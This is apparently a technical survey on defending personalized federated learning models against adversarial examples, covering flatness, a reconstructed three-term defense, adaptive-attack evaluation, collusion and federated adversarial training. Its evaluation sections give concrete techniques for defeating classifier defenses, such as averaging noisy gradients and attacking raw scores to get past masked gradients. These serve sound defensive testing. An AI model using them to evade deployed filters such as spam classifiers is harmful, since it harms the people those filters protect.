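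To explain the improvement, Zhang and colleagues analyzed a linear classifier with one reliable feature, whose sign a small attack can't flip, and many weak features that an attacker can easily reverse. If the weak features have average strength m, adversarial training with a budget of ε multiplies the relative weight on the reliable feature by m/(m − ε), so a budget of half of m doubles it. SAM multiplies it by only about 1 + ⅔ρ², or 1.06 for ρ = 0.3, which adversarial training matches with a budget of less than 6 percent of m. In this model, lowering parameter sensitivity improves robustness, but far less directly than training on altered inputs.

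Flatness also seems to matter for models that do train on adversarial examples. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured how much such models' loss on adversarial inputs changes when the weights change. Flatter models tended to keep more of their robustness on new examples. Flatness decreased markedly as the models overfitted during training, so stopping early gave a flatter model. Their measures don't depend on the scale of the weights, which rules out simple rescaling as the cause, but the evidence is still a correlation.

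### Flatness in personalized federated learning

In *Flexible Sharpness-Aware Personalized Federated Learning* (2025), Xing, Zhan and colleagues propose FedFSA, which applies SAM more strongly to some layers than to others. They define a layer's perturbation sensitivity as the change in loss when the client removes SAM's uphill move from that layer alone. To first order, this is |∇L_k · e_k|, where ∇L_k is the loss gradient with respect to layer k's weights and e_k is the move in that layer.

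Their algorithm approximates the sensitivity by treating the difference between the global model and the locally trained one as the perturbation, and the accumulated weight change as the gradient. The sensitivity then reduces to the squared change in the layer's weights during local training. Each client ranks its layers by this number and uses a larger ρ for the top few in the next round. On CIFAR-100, ρ was 0.9 in the two highest-ranked layers and 0.05 in the rest. The ranking adds almost no computation, but how far a layer's weights moved is only a rough guide to how sharply the loss curves.

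Xing and colleagues divided each data set unevenly among 100 clients, 10 percent of which took part in each round. On one split of CIFAR-100, FedFSA had a clean accuracy of 60.9 percent, compared with 41.1 percent for fine-tuned FedAvg and 51.0 percent for MoFedSAM, which uses SAM and momentum without singling out layers. FedFSA led MoFedSAM by at most 0.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and did not lead it on FMNIST.

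Enlarging ρ in the lowest-ranked layers gave the worst final results, but on CIFAR-10 with a deeper network, choosing layers at random worked about as well as using the ranking. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't explain the improvement theoretically. They measured only clean accuracy, so their results support flatness as a way to improve personalized models but don't show that it stops attacks.

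Using FedFSA together with Fan and Chen's term would pull the same weights in opposite directions. FedFSA flattens the loss most strongly in the layers where a client's model has moved furthest from the global one, and these layers usually contribute a large part of Δ. A client that relies on differences in weights to make its peers' adversarial examples fail would want high sensitivity in those same layers.

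### What the first layer implies

Most networks begin by multiplying the input by a weight matrix W. Let z = Wx be the result and u the gradient of the loss with respect to z. By the chain rule,

∇_W L = u xᵀ and ∇ₓL = Wᵀu

The norm of the weight gradient is ‖u‖ · ‖x‖. The norm of the input gradient is at most ‖W‖ · ‖u‖, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Eliminating ‖u‖ gives

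‖∇ₓL‖ ≤ (‖W‖ / ‖x‖) · ‖∇_W L‖

Ma and Ying derived this bound for the network's output, and the same steps work for the loss. For the spam filter, ‖W‖ = 5, ‖x‖ = 2.24 and the weight gradient has norm 0.447. The bound is 5/2.24 × 0.447 = 1.0, which is also the actual input gradient norm. With a single score, the weight and input gradient norms rise and fall together unless ‖W‖ changes.

Lowering the first layer's parameter sensitivity therefore lowers an upper bound on input sensitivity, provided that ‖W‖ doesn't grow. Raising the parameter sensitivity raises that bound, so the input gradient can grow but doesn't have to. Suppose that Wᵀ scales vectors in one direction by 5 and in another by 0.5. A vector u of length 1 in the first direction gives an input gradient of norm 5, and so does a u of length 10 in the second, although the parameter sensitivity is ten times as high in the second case.

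This escape has a limit if 0.5 is the smallest factor by which Wᵀ stretches any vector. The norm of the input gradient is then at least 0.5‖u‖, so if ‖u‖ keeps growing, the gradient must eventually grow too unless W shrinks. If the layer has more units than inputs, Wᵀ maps some nonzero vectors to zero, so this lower bound no longer holds.

Ma and Ying's experiments suggest that ordinary training doesn't separate sensitivity to parameters from sensitivity to inputs. They trained a fully connected network on FMNIST and a convolutional one on CIFAR-10 with various learning rates and batch sizes. Solutions with larger gradients with respect to the weights also had larger gradients with respect to the inputs, with a strong correlation between the two. Large learning rates and small batches tended to make both small. However, their training didn't reward reducing this correlation. An objective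 that raises parameter sensitivity while penalizing input sensitivity might weaken it, so a client that uses both terms should record both gradient norms.

The derivation also treats every entry of W as a separate weight. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights across an image, and contributions from different positions can cancel in the weight gradient without canceling in the input gradient. The bound therefore does not hold in this simple form for convolutional layers, although the correlation did appear in Ma and Ying's convolutional network.

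If the term covers only a private head, as would make sense under FedRep, it doesn't directly raise the first layer's sensitivity. The norm of the head's weight gradient is the size of the prediction error times the length of the feature vector entering the head. The client can raise this norm through larger errors, which are undesirable, or by training the body to produce longer feature vectors. Wang and colleagues' top-layer penalty shortens these vectors. A body that produces longer ones usually amplifies its input more, which also increases the input gradient unless the head's weights shrink to offset it.

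### Convergence, averaging and generalization

Raising parameter sensitivity can make training unstable. For squared error and a single example that the model f fits exactly, each gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum, along the steepest direction, by 1 − η‖∇_θf‖². The steps diverge if ‖∇_θf‖² exceeds 2/η. Xing and colleagues' clients used η = 0.1, which gives a limit of 20. Ma and Ying show that random batches make it even harder to stay near a sharp minimum. A client that maximizes sensitivity may therefore need a smaller learning rate, which reduces its progress in the few local passes of each round.

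Averaging is also riskier when the loss curves sharply. If a client's weights are near a minimum and the server's average is a distance r away, in a direction where the loss has curvature h, replacing the weights with the average raises the client's loss by about ½hr². For h = 4 and r = 0.5, the rise is 0.5, and doubling the curvature doubles it. A client could avoid much of this increase by applying the term only to private weights. Under full sharing, it might have to average less or stay closer to the global model. Averaging less could increase transfer, since *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* found that averaging reduces it, and staying closer shrinks the differences in weights that the defense relies on.

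A client can also raise its model's sensitivity to the parameters without changing the model's predictions. Suppose a model's score is v · u · x, with u = 2, v = 3 and x = 1. The squared gradient of the score with respect to the two weights is 3² + 2² = 13. Multiplying u by ten and dividing v by ten raises the squared gradient to about 400, but the score and the input gradient both stay at 6, so any adversarial example works on the model as it did before.

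The rescaling does matter when the server averages the clients' weights. A client with weights (2, 3) and another with (20, 0.3) have identical models, but averaging their weights gives (11, 1.65), which produces a score of about 18 instead of 6. Networks with ReLU activations, which pass positive signals unchanged and block negative ones, allow the same kind of rescaling between layers. The sensitivity term should therefore measure changes relative to the size of the weights, as Stutz and colleagues did when they measured flatness.

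Generalization may suffer too. The PAC-Bayesian training objective of Wang and colleagues includes the parameter-Hessian trace as a positive term, so a higher trace weakens the guarantee. Clients with little data would probably be affected most, because limited local data already makes personalized models prone to overfitting, as Xing and colleagues point out. These arguments don't prove that a moderate sensitivity term would lower accuracy, but they are a good reason to start with a small κ and compare clean accuracy on each client's held-out data with and without the term.

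### Clients with nearly identical weights

However large M is, it can't separate two clients that have the same weights, as all clients do under FedAvg. If the weights differ only slightly, M must be very large to separate them. To lower the cosine to 0.8, the part of MΔ perpendicular to the attacker's gradient must be 0.75 times as long as that gradient, which is 1.5 for a gradient of norm 2.0. M must then stretch Δ by a factor of 1.5 if Δ has length 1, but by a factor of 150 if Δ has length 0.01. A model that sensitive would probably be very hard to train.

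Differences this small are likely between clients with similar data, and between clients trained using Ditto with a strong penalty. Adversarial examples transfer especially well between these clients, so the sensitivity term would help least where a defense is most needed.

Even clients with different data may train much of the network in the same way. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* also tested FedCCFA, which groups clients by the similarity of their updates. Two of its four clients had engines with one type of fault, and the other two had engines with two types. Once each client had a private head, their updates to the shared body were so similar that in each of three runs the algorithm put all four clients in one group. In a federation like this, most of the useful difference between clients would have to come from their heads. If the heads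 are also nearly the same, the clients can either reduce their input gradients or more directly train their models to differ.

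## Training with all three terms and testing the result

A client combines the three terms by computing its loss on a noisy input, adding the trace penalty and subtracting the sensitivity term:

L(θ, x + ξ, y) + λ · ‖x‖² · tr(H) − κ · min(S, S_max)

Training minimizes this total, so the minus sign rewards high parameter sensitivity. The noise ξ has standard deviation σ, H is the input Hessian at the noisy input, S is the chosen measure of parameter sensitivity and S_max is its cap. Fan and Chen's abstract gives no formulas, so this objective and the training round below are reconstructions. The reconstructions multiply the trace by the squared length of the input, which is an interpretation of the term "input-scaled".

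### One client's round

1. The client receives the shared layers from the server and joins them to its private ones.
2. For each batch, it draws new noise ξ and adds it to the inputs.
3. It computes the loss L₀ at x + ξ.
4. It draws a random sign vector v and computes the losses L₊ and L₋ at x + ξ + hv and x + ξ − hv, where h is a small step. The trace estimate is (L₊ + L₋ − 2L₀)/h², which it multiplies by λ‖x‖² and adds to L₀.
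5. It computes S for each example, applies the cap and subtracts κ times the result.
6. It averages the total over the batch and takes one gradient step on the weights.
7. After the last batch, it uploads the layers that its personalization method shares and keeps the others.

The client has to compute S example by example because gradients can cancel in a batch. If two messages have gradients of +1 and −1 for the same weight, the gradient of their average loss is zero, although each squared gradient is 1.

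The trace estimate in step 4 is closely related to the noise in step 2. Write a for λ‖x‖², the full weight on the trace. The loss and the penalty together are

(1 − 2a/h²) · L₀ + (a/h²) · (L₊ + L₋)

If a = h²/2, the L₀ term disappears and the average of L₊ and L₋ remains. The client is then training on a second kind of noise, which moves every coordinate up or down by h. For the two-feature spam filter with no Gaussian noise, v = (1, 1) and h = 0.1, the losses on either side of the message are 0.117 and 0.408. Their average is 0.262, which matches the ordinary loss of 0.223 plus a penalty of 0.005 × 7.85.

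If a is larger than h²/2, the loss at the noisy input gets a negative weight. With a = 0.00125 and h = 0.01, that weight is −24, and each neighboring point has a weight of 12.5. A network could then lower the objective by making the loss high at the input and lower around it. Setting h to at least √(2a), which is 0.05 here, prevents the negative weight. The client could also set the batch's average trace penalty to zero whenever it is negative.

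### Keeping the sensitivity term under control

The sensitivity term can overpower the ordinary loss, as the spam filter shows. Let S be the squared norm of the loss gradient with respect to the weights, which for this filter is (1 − p)²‖x‖², or 0.2 at p = 0.8. Without noise or a trace penalty, the client minimizes

−ln p − κ(1 − p)²‖x‖²

Raising p always lowers this total if κ is below 2/‖x‖², which is 0.4 for the example message. With κ = 1 and no cap, the sensitivity term makes the total fall as p falls whenever p is between 0.11 and 0.89. Training would therefore lower the spam message's p from 0.8 to 0.11, where the filter lets it through. A cap of S_max = 0.5 stops the decline at p = 0.68, so the filter still catches the message.

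If S is instead the squared gradient of the score, it equals ‖x‖² for this filter. This doesn't depend on the weights, so the term has no effect on training.

It is easy to get the sign of κS wrong without noticing. Adding κS instead of subtracting it penalizes parameter sensitivity, much as sharpness-aware minimization does, and may well improve both clean and robust accuracy. Good accuracy therefore doesn't confirm that the sign is correct. To check, the client should compare S with its value in an otherwise identical run at κ = 0. S should be higher if the sign is correct.

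### Which layers each term affects

The input noise and the trace penalty act on the whole model. The sensitivity term makes most sense for weights that differ between clients:

| Method | Weights in the sensitivity term | What the client uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | All, but only after federated training ends | Nothing from the fine-tuning |
| Ditto | All the personal weights | The change in its copy of the global model |
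| FedRep | The head | The body |
| FedBN | The normalization parameters | Everything else |

FedRep trains the head and the body in turn, which limits how a client can raise the head's loss gradient. While the body is frozen, the client can do so only by making larger errors. It can also produce longer feature vectors when it trains the body, but it then shares that change with everyone. The mixed derivative M suits FedRep better because it also depends on the head's own weights, although computing it takes extra backward passes.

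Ditto clients also have to decide whether to use the defense when they train their copies of the global model. If they use it only on their personal models, every hostile client has an undefended global model to use as a surrogate, with gradients that the defense has not distorted.

### Tuning the three strengths

The federation should first train without any of the terms, fill in the attacker-by-victim table and set a minimum clean accuracy for each client. It should use separate inputs for tuning and for the final test. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* instead selected the best round of each run on the same test set that it used to report results, which probably makes those results somewhat optimistic.

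Tuning the noise first, with λ and κ at zero, is sensible because noise is the simplest term to implement and its strength suggests a starting value for the trace penalty. As σ increases, the federation should track each client's clean accuracy on its own training data. If one client's accuracy drops much faster than the others', its inputs may have a smaller spread, and that client needs rescaled inputs or a smaller σ.

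A reasonable first value for the trace penalty's weight λ is the one that makes λ‖x‖² equal to σ²/2. With σ = 0.05 and an image of 3,072 numbers whose typical size is 0.5, ‖x‖² is 768 and λ is about 0.0000016. When the noise is weak, this doubles the total weight on curvature. Noise alone would give the same total weight at σ = 0.07, so the federation should also train a model with that noise and no trace penalty. If that model does equally well, the trace penalty is only acting as extra noise, and it takes about three times the computation per batch. At higher values of λ, the federation should track the Jacobian norm and the smallest input change that fools the model, because a falling trace may only mean that the scores have been rescaled.

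The federation should add the sensitivity term last, because changing the gradient's direction helps only if something else keeps the gradient short. It should start with a small κ and record the input gradient norm and the cosine between clients' gradients. A lower cosine brings no gain if the gradient grows in proportion. The federation should also measure each client's loss before and after the client receives the server's average, because a growing increase in loss means averaging is damaging the sharper models. If κ = 0 does as well within the variation between runs, there is no reason to keep the term.

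Trying four values of each strength in this order requires training 12 federations, while trying every combination would require 64. The shorter search can miss good combinations, so the federation should retest neighboring values of σ and λ after choosing κ.

An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, needs to test all eight combinations of the three terms. Removing one term at a time can mislead here because noise and the trace penalty partly have the same effect. Suppose that robust accuracy is 45 percent with both, 43 percent without the noise, 44 percent without the trace penalty and 20 percent without either. Neither seems to matter much when removed alone, since accuracy drops by only 1 or 2 points, but removing both lowers it by 25 points.

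### What Fan and Chen report

Fan and Chen's abstract presents the three-part defense as a way to improve robustness but doesn't report robust accuracy with or without it. A public benchmark listing for the paper names the data sets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic sign photographs.

The abstract also omits most of the details needed to judge the defense: the names of the personalized methods, how the data were divided among clients, which attacks were used and at what budgets, how much the defense reduces clean accuracy, what each term contributes, and how long training takes.

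The benchmark listing measures vulnerability by "attack deviation" but doesn't define the term. If it means the drop in accuracy in percentage points, attacks with very different success rates can have the same value. Falls from 80 to 32 percent and from 50 to 2 percent are both drops of 48 points, but the attack success rates are 60 and 96 percent. If it means a difference in losses, it depends on how confident the models are. Without a definition, it isn't clear whether a good defense should have a high or a low value.

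All three data sets contain small photographs, so results on them would be weak evidence of how well the defense works for mail filters or large medical scans. The other federated studies discussed so far don't test the three terms together, so they aren't independent replications. Until someone publishes a replication, the defense is best treated as a plausible proposal with unknown benefit.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defense

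A defense that looks excellent against a fixed attack can fail against an adaptive one, which is designed with knowledge of the defense. In the aircraft-engine study, a server rule called Krum, which keeps only the client update closest to its neighbors, cut a backdoor's success rate from 95 to 6 percent. The trigger was fixed in advance, and the author does not claim that Krum would stop an attacker who knew about it. The study cites work by Foroughi and colleagues in which a backdoor designed to resemble benign updates succeeded up to 97 percent of the time and got past a variant of Krum.

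The same thing has happened repeatedly with defenses against adversarial examples. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defenses from a 2018 machine-learning conference in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Seven relied on gradients that misled the attacker, and adapted attacks broke six of these completely and the other partly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen more defenses, although the original evaluations had already attempted adaptive attacks. No single standard attack is therefore enough, and an evaluation of the three-term defense should include at least these tests:

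| Test | What to do | A result that casts doubt on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Average the attack's gradients over more draws | Robust accuracy keeps falling |
| Misleading gradients | Compare one-step, many-step and gradient-free attacks, with and without the victim's weights | A weaker attack beats a stronger one |
| Stronger transfer attacks | Add steps, random starts and surrogates | Accuracy falls well below the reported figure |
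| Collusion | Let several clients combine their models | The gain shrinks as clients join |
| Same training terms | Vary how the attacker trains its own model | The gain depends on one kind of surrogate |
| Larger budgets | Raise ε in stages | Accuracy levels off above chance |
| Clients and runs | Report every client over repeated runs | A few clients or one lucky run explain the gain |

### Noise and misleading gradients

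If clients add noise at prediction, the gradient from one noisy copy is a poor guide to the model's average behavior. Suppose the random part of the gradient is three times as long as the average gradient and perpendicular to it. The cosine between a single noisy gradient and the average is then 0.32. Averaging over ten independent draws raises it to 0.73, and averaging over 100 raises it to 0.96. An evaluation with one draw per step would probably overstate the defense's robustness against an attacker who averages more draws. The evaluator should increase the number of draws until robust accuracy stops falling. If clients add noise only during training, the finished model is deterministic and no averaging is needed.

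Even without noise, an attack can fail against a very confident model and make it look more robust than it is. If a client multiplies the spam filter's weights and bias by 100, the filter gives the same answers as before, but its score on the example message is now 139. In 32-bit arithmetic, the gradient of the loss rounds to exactly zero. PGD then doesn't move the input at all, and its success rate is zero, although a change of length 0.28 still reaches the decision boundary. Attacking the score itself avoids this problem, because the score's gradient becomes 100 times longer but keeps its direction. For a network with more than two classes, the evaluator can attack the difference between the correct class's score and the highest score among the wrong classes.

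Comparing attacks of different strengths can reveal other failures. PGD with many steps should do at least as well as FGSM, and a white-box attack, which uses the victim's exact weights, should do at least as well as an attack transferred from a peer. If the transferred attack does better, the white-box attack has missed input changes that fool the model, and the accuracy measured under it is too high. Gradient-free attacks are a further check because they use only the model's outputs.

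Raising the budget checks the attack against a known result. If pixels range from 0 to 1, an L-infinity budget of 0.5 allows the attacker to turn every image into the same uniform gray. The model must then assign all these images to the same class, so with ten equally common classes it can be right at most 10 percent of the time. If an attack leaves accuracy at 40 percent with this budget, the attack is too weak, and its results at smaller budgets are suspect. Results at intermediate budgets are also worth reporting, since a defense may help a great deal at 2/255 and hardly at all at 8/255.

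### Better surrogates and colluding clients

The attacker's own model is the most obvious surrogate, but the attacker can also fine-tune a copy of it without the three terms or with different strengths. An evaluation should include all of these surrogates, along with attacks designed to transfer and several random starts for each. It should count an input as lost if any attack changes the victim's correct answer. This is realistic for a spammer, who can send every version. If two attacks each succeed on 30 percent of the messages, together they may succeed on 30 to 60 percent.

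A defended surrogate also makes some measures of transfer hard to interpret. Xiong and colleagues define transferability by the difference between the attacker's and the victim's losses on the same adversarial example, with a smaller difference meaning stronger transfer. For a two-class filter, an example with losses of 0.15 and 0.11 fools neither model, yet the difference is only 0.04. An example that fools both, with losses of 3.0 and 1.2, has a difference of 1.8 and is therefore rated as weaker transfer. The evaluator should also report the attack's success rate on each model.

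Several colluding clients can combine their models to find the changes that their peers have in common. Suppose that all clients' input gradients have the same length and that every pair has a cosine of c. If k colluding clients average their gradients, the cosine between that average and a victim's gradient is

c · √(k / (1 + (k − 1)c))

The table shows the effect of a defense that halves c from 0.6 to 0.3:

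| Colluding clients | Cosine without the defense | Cosine with the defense | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 45% |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 38% |
| Very many | 0.77 | 0.55 | 29% |

Collusion undoes part of the benefit of making models different, but it doesn't weaken the benefit of reducing the victim's gradient norm in the same way. If the gain from the three-term defense shrinks quickly as more clients join the attack, it probably came from lower cosine similarity between the models' gradients, which the sensitivity term is meant to produce.

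A single attacker may gain some of the same advantage by making small random changes to its own weights and averaging the gradients. This works to the extent that the random changes resemble the real differences between clients. This attack is a natural adaptive test of the sensitivity term, which relies on small weight differences to change the gradient's direction.

Colluding clients can also pool their data. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, attackers with 3 percent of the clients' data reached an attack rate of over 80 percent. An evaluation of collusion should therefore let attackers both average the gradients of their existing models and train a new surrogate on their combined data.

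### Reading the results client by client

Research on personalized federated learning mostly aims to improve average or top performance, as Qu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *How to Prevent the Poor Performance Clients for Personalized Federated Learning?*, point out. The following invented results for five mail providers show why that isn't enough for judging a defense. Robust accuracy is the average over attacks by the other four providers, and all figures are percentages:

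| Provider | Share of test messages | Clean, before | Clean, after | Robust, before | Robust, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 90 | 89 | 30 | 52 |
| B | 25 | 88 | 86 | 28 | 49 |
| C | 20 | 85 | 84 | 35 | 50 |
| D | 10 | 82 | 79 | 40 | 47 |
| E | 5 | 75 | 60 | 22 | 12 |
| Mean of the providers | | 84 | 80 | 31 | 42 |

Mean robust accuracy rises by 11 points while clean accuracy falls by about 4, a tradeoff many federations would accept. But provider E, already the most exposed, loses 15 points of clean accuracy and 10 of robust accuracy. Weighting providers by their number of messages would make E's losses even harder to see, because E contributes only one message in twenty. The weighted mean robust accuracy rises from 31 to 48 percent.

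With the defense, E's robust accuracy fell from 22 to 12 percent, partly because E made more mistakes on clean inputs and partly because the attack succeeded more often. The attack's success rate, the share of correct answers it overturned, rose from 71 to 80 percent for E. Had it stayed at 71 percent, the lower clean accuracy alone would have reduced robust accuracy to about 18 percent. For the other four providers, the success rate fell from between 51 and 68 percent to between 40 and 43 percent.

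E should first check its accuracy on its own training data. If that has fallen too, the noise or the trace penalty is probably too strong for E's inputs. If only test accuracy has fallen, the sensitivity term is a more likely cause, especially if E has little data. Rerunning the federation with each term switched off for E alone would help show which one is responsible. But if the providers share the body of the network, E's model will still be affected by the others' training. The federation should also check E's column in the attacker-by-victim table, because an average of 12 percent could include one peer whose attacks almost always succeed.

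A small client's results are also uncertain. If E has 100 test messages, a fall from 22 to 12 percent has a standard error of about 5 points when the evaluator treats the two measurements as independent. Comparing the answers message by message usually gives a more precise estimate. More test messages also reduce this error, but not the variation between training runs.

That variation can be large. In the aircraft-engine study, FedProx closed about 30 percent of the accuracy gap between local and centralized training in some runs and only 6 percent in others. Another method closed 3 percent of the gap in a single run but 10 percent on average over three runs. The author repeated the main experiments three to five times and disclosed that the final results included one of the runs used to choose the best settings. Using new random seeds for all the final runs would avoid the bias from reusing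 that run. The evaluator should keep each client's data fixed across these runs, since otherwise "provider E" would be a different client each time.

Five runs may be too few for a formal test. The study compared paired runs with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the positive and negative ones balance. Suppose that E's robust accuracy changes by −14, −3, −18, −9 and −6 points in five runs. Accuracy falls in every run, but the two-sided p-value is 2/2⁵, or 0.0625, the smallest that five pairs can give. With six runs in agreement, it would be 0.031. A federation that tests forty clients separately at the 5 percent level should expect about two false positives if the defense has no effect, so it should confirm any client's apparent loss in new runs.

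## Choosing between these terms, adversarial training and more diverse models

Random noise, trace penalties and sensitivity terms are meant to make a model robust without training it on adversarial examples. Adversarial training adds such examples to the training data, and far more evidence supports it. A federation can also try to make its clients' models less alike, or clean suspicious inputs before classifying them.

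### Federated adversarial training

Zizzo and colleagues introduced federated adversarial training (FAT) in 2020. Each client attacks its own current model during local training, then trains on the altered inputs with their correct labels. The server averages the weights as usual. The goal is to find weights w that minimize the average over the training data of

max L(w, x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

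PGD approximates this maximum, and each of its steps takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. Kim and colleagues tested a version in which clients alter half of their examples using ten steps of PGD. If a client has 1,000 images and makes new adversarial examples for every pass over them, each pass needs 6,000 gradient computations instead of 1,000. Making new ones only every tenth pass lowers the average to 1,500 per pass, but the examples then target an increasingly outdated model.

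Kim and colleagues used the same data, the same 40 clients and the same attack as in their tests of undefended models. These are the mean accuracies with adversarial training:

| Data | Training | Clean | Attack by a peer | Attack by the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FAT | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Local adversarial | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | pFedDef | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
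| Faces | FAT | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Faces | Local adversarial | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Faces | pFedDef | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Fake news | FAT | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Fake news | Local adversarial | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Fake news | pFedDef | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

FAT works very well against the outsider, raising accuracy under its attack on CIFAR-10 from 0.02 to 0.77. It helps much less against peers, who hold the victim's exact weights under FedAvg, and on the fake news data it didn't help against them at all. It also lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0.93 to 0.80, though not on the other two data sets.

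Uneven data make FAT less effective. Xiong and colleagues trained VGG11 on CIFAR-10. With evenly split data, FAT lowered clean accuracy from 94.5 to 93.5 percent and kept 82 percent accuracy under one of their transferred attacks. With unevenly split data, FAT lowered clean accuracy by a similar amount, from 87.0 to 86.1 percent, but accuracy under attack was only 48 percent, a much smaller gain in robustness. Clients also made three local passes per round in the uneven tests and only one in the even tests, so the data may not explain the whole difference.

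### Adding personalization

pFedDef, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, combines adversarial training with FedEM. The clients train FedEM's base models, of which there are three in these tests, on both clean and adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 this raised accuracy under a peer's attack from FAT's 0.30 to 0.48, which is the 60 percent relative gain that the paper reports. In absolute terms the gain is 18 points, and clean accuracy was 14 points lower than with FAT.

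The benefits of personalization and adversarial training roughly add up. Under a peer's attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 0.00 with neither, 0.13 with personalization alone, 0.30 with adversarial training alone and 0.48 with both. Kim and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the clients' models moving further apart. The distance between their decision boundaries on adversarial inputs grew from 4.5 to 32.7, but the alignment of their input gradients barely changed. Much of the gain therefore probably came from each model becoming harder to attack rather than from their gradients becoming less aligned.

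pFedDef also lets stronger devices do some of the work for weaker ones. The federation sets a target share of adversarial examples, such as one half, and clients that can't reach it make as many as they can. Clients with spare capacity then raise their own share in small steps, as long as this brings each base model closer to the target. Suppose that two clients have equal amounts of similar data and one can't make any adversarial examples. If the other can alter 70 percent of its data, the overall share is 35 percent. In tests on CIFAR-10, this sharing helped most when few clients had capacity to spare. It can't help a weak client much if no strong client has similar data, because the two then rely on different base models.

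Kim and colleagues also tested collusion by averaging the perturbations from up to three attackers with different kinds of data. Attacks on FedEM succeeded more often with more attackers, but pFedDef remained robust. A simpler method is to train a shared model with FAT and then fine-tune it on each client's own data. Fine-tuning raised the model's robustness against single attackers to nearly pFedDef's level, although clean accuracy eventually fell as the clients overfitted.

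### Fine-tuning large pretrained models

Adversarial training of a large network is expensive in memory and communication as well as computation. Qi, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Lorica*, reduce all three by starting from a vision transformer, a type of image network, that has already learned from a large photograph collection. Their method extends Sylva, an earlier system of theirs, and has two phases:

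1. Clients freeze the pretrained weights and train small added matrices, together with a private classifier, on adversarial examples. They upload only the added matrices. The server combines them into a global version and a separate version for each group of similar clients, and a penalty keeps each client close to a blend of the two.
2. Each client picks a few layers whose retraining should raise clean accuracy without losing much robustness, and trains only those on clean data.

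In a preliminary test with the medium transformer, clients trained about 1 million weights instead of 85 million. With the largest transformer, the full method cut memory from 11.4 to 5.4 gigabytes and the time for one training pass on a fast graphics card from 750 to 430 seconds. Upload time fell from 50 seconds to less than one. With the smallest transformer, uploads were already short, so there was little or no saving.

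The main comparison used 15 clients with mildly uneven data. These are accuracies in percent for the medium-sized transformer on CIFAR-10. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that also penalizes differences between a model's predictions on clean and altered inputs, and the grey-box attacker knows only the public pretrained network:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Grey-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
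| FedAvg with PGD examples | 39.3 | 45.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| FedAvg with TRADES | 50.1 | 45.0 | 43.4 | 43.6 |
| Sylva | 59.0 | 52.9 | 55.0 | 51.9 |
| Lorica | 60.8 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 53.2 |

The paper's headline gains of up to 55.0 percent in clean accuracy and 35.3 percent in robustness are relative to the first row, the weakest baseline. Lorica scores 11 points higher than TRADES in clean accuracy and 14 points higher under PGD, but only about 2 points higher than Sylva on each.

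Some of these results suggest that the attacks were weak. The model in the first row is more accurate under attack than on clean images, although an attacker could always leave an image unchanged. Lorica's accuracy is also higher under PGD than under one-step FGSM, and higher under both than under the grey-box attack, which uses less information. Different budgets could explain this order, but the attack descriptions don't state them. Qi and colleagues didn't test attacks from one client on another. A hostile client would know the pretrained network and the shared matrices, but not the victim's classifier or retrained layers.

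### Filtering the image before training on it

Xiong and colleagues add a filter to FAT based on singular value decomposition, which expresses an image as a weighted sum of simple patterns, each the product of one column and one row of numbers. The weights are called singular values. A 32 × 32 image has up to 32 patterns per color. The client learns a multiplier for each singular value, so it can turn down patterns that an attacker exploits. If the singular values are 12, 3 and 0.4 and the multipliers are 1, 0.9 and 0.2, the filtered values are 12, 2.7 and 0.08. The third pattern nearly disappears, along with any real detail in it. Each multiplier depends only on where a pattern ranks by singular value in the image, not on what it shows.

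The client trains the multipliers and the model's weights together, with equal emphasis on clean and adversarial examples. Averaging the weights then spreads the robustness each client has learned. The published algorithm doesn't average the multipliers, so each client presumably keeps its own.

These are the results on unevenly split data, in percent, under the same transferred attack as before. WRN28 is a larger network:

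| Data and network | Clean, FAT | Clean, with filter | Attacked, FAT | Attacked, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 86.1 | 83.6 | 47.5 | 52.6 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN28 | 74.5 | 77.5 | 47.5 | 56.7 |
| House numbers, VGG11 | 93.6 | 94.1 | 27.6 | 29.0 |
| House numbers, WRN28 | 90.8 | 92.0 | 23.5 | 25.2 |

The filter improved accuracy under every attack tested, by between 1 and 9 points, but the model still misclassified more than two-thirds of the attacked house-number images. The paper doesn't report training times. It also doesn't report how much results varied between runs, so some of the smaller gains could be due to chance.

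### Making the models less alike

Adversarial training makes each model harder to fool. Another approach is to make the models so different that an attack on one fails on the others. In *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks*, Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2024) trained three, five or seven networks, each on one participant's separate share of the data, and averaged their predictions. In every test, each participant tuned its own learning rate, momentum and weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. In some tests, they also chose each network's architecture, optimizer or learning-rate schedule at random. The baseline was an ordinary ensemble, whose networks all trained on the full data set.

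On CIFAR-10 with seven networks, the ensemble had 94 percent clean accuracy and 37 percent robustness. With separate data and tuning, clean accuracy was 81 percent and robustness was 74 percent. A regression over all the experiments associated independent tuning with a gain of 35 points and each additional network with a gain of 3 points. Varying the architecture, optimizer or schedule, or dividing the data unevenly, made no significant difference.

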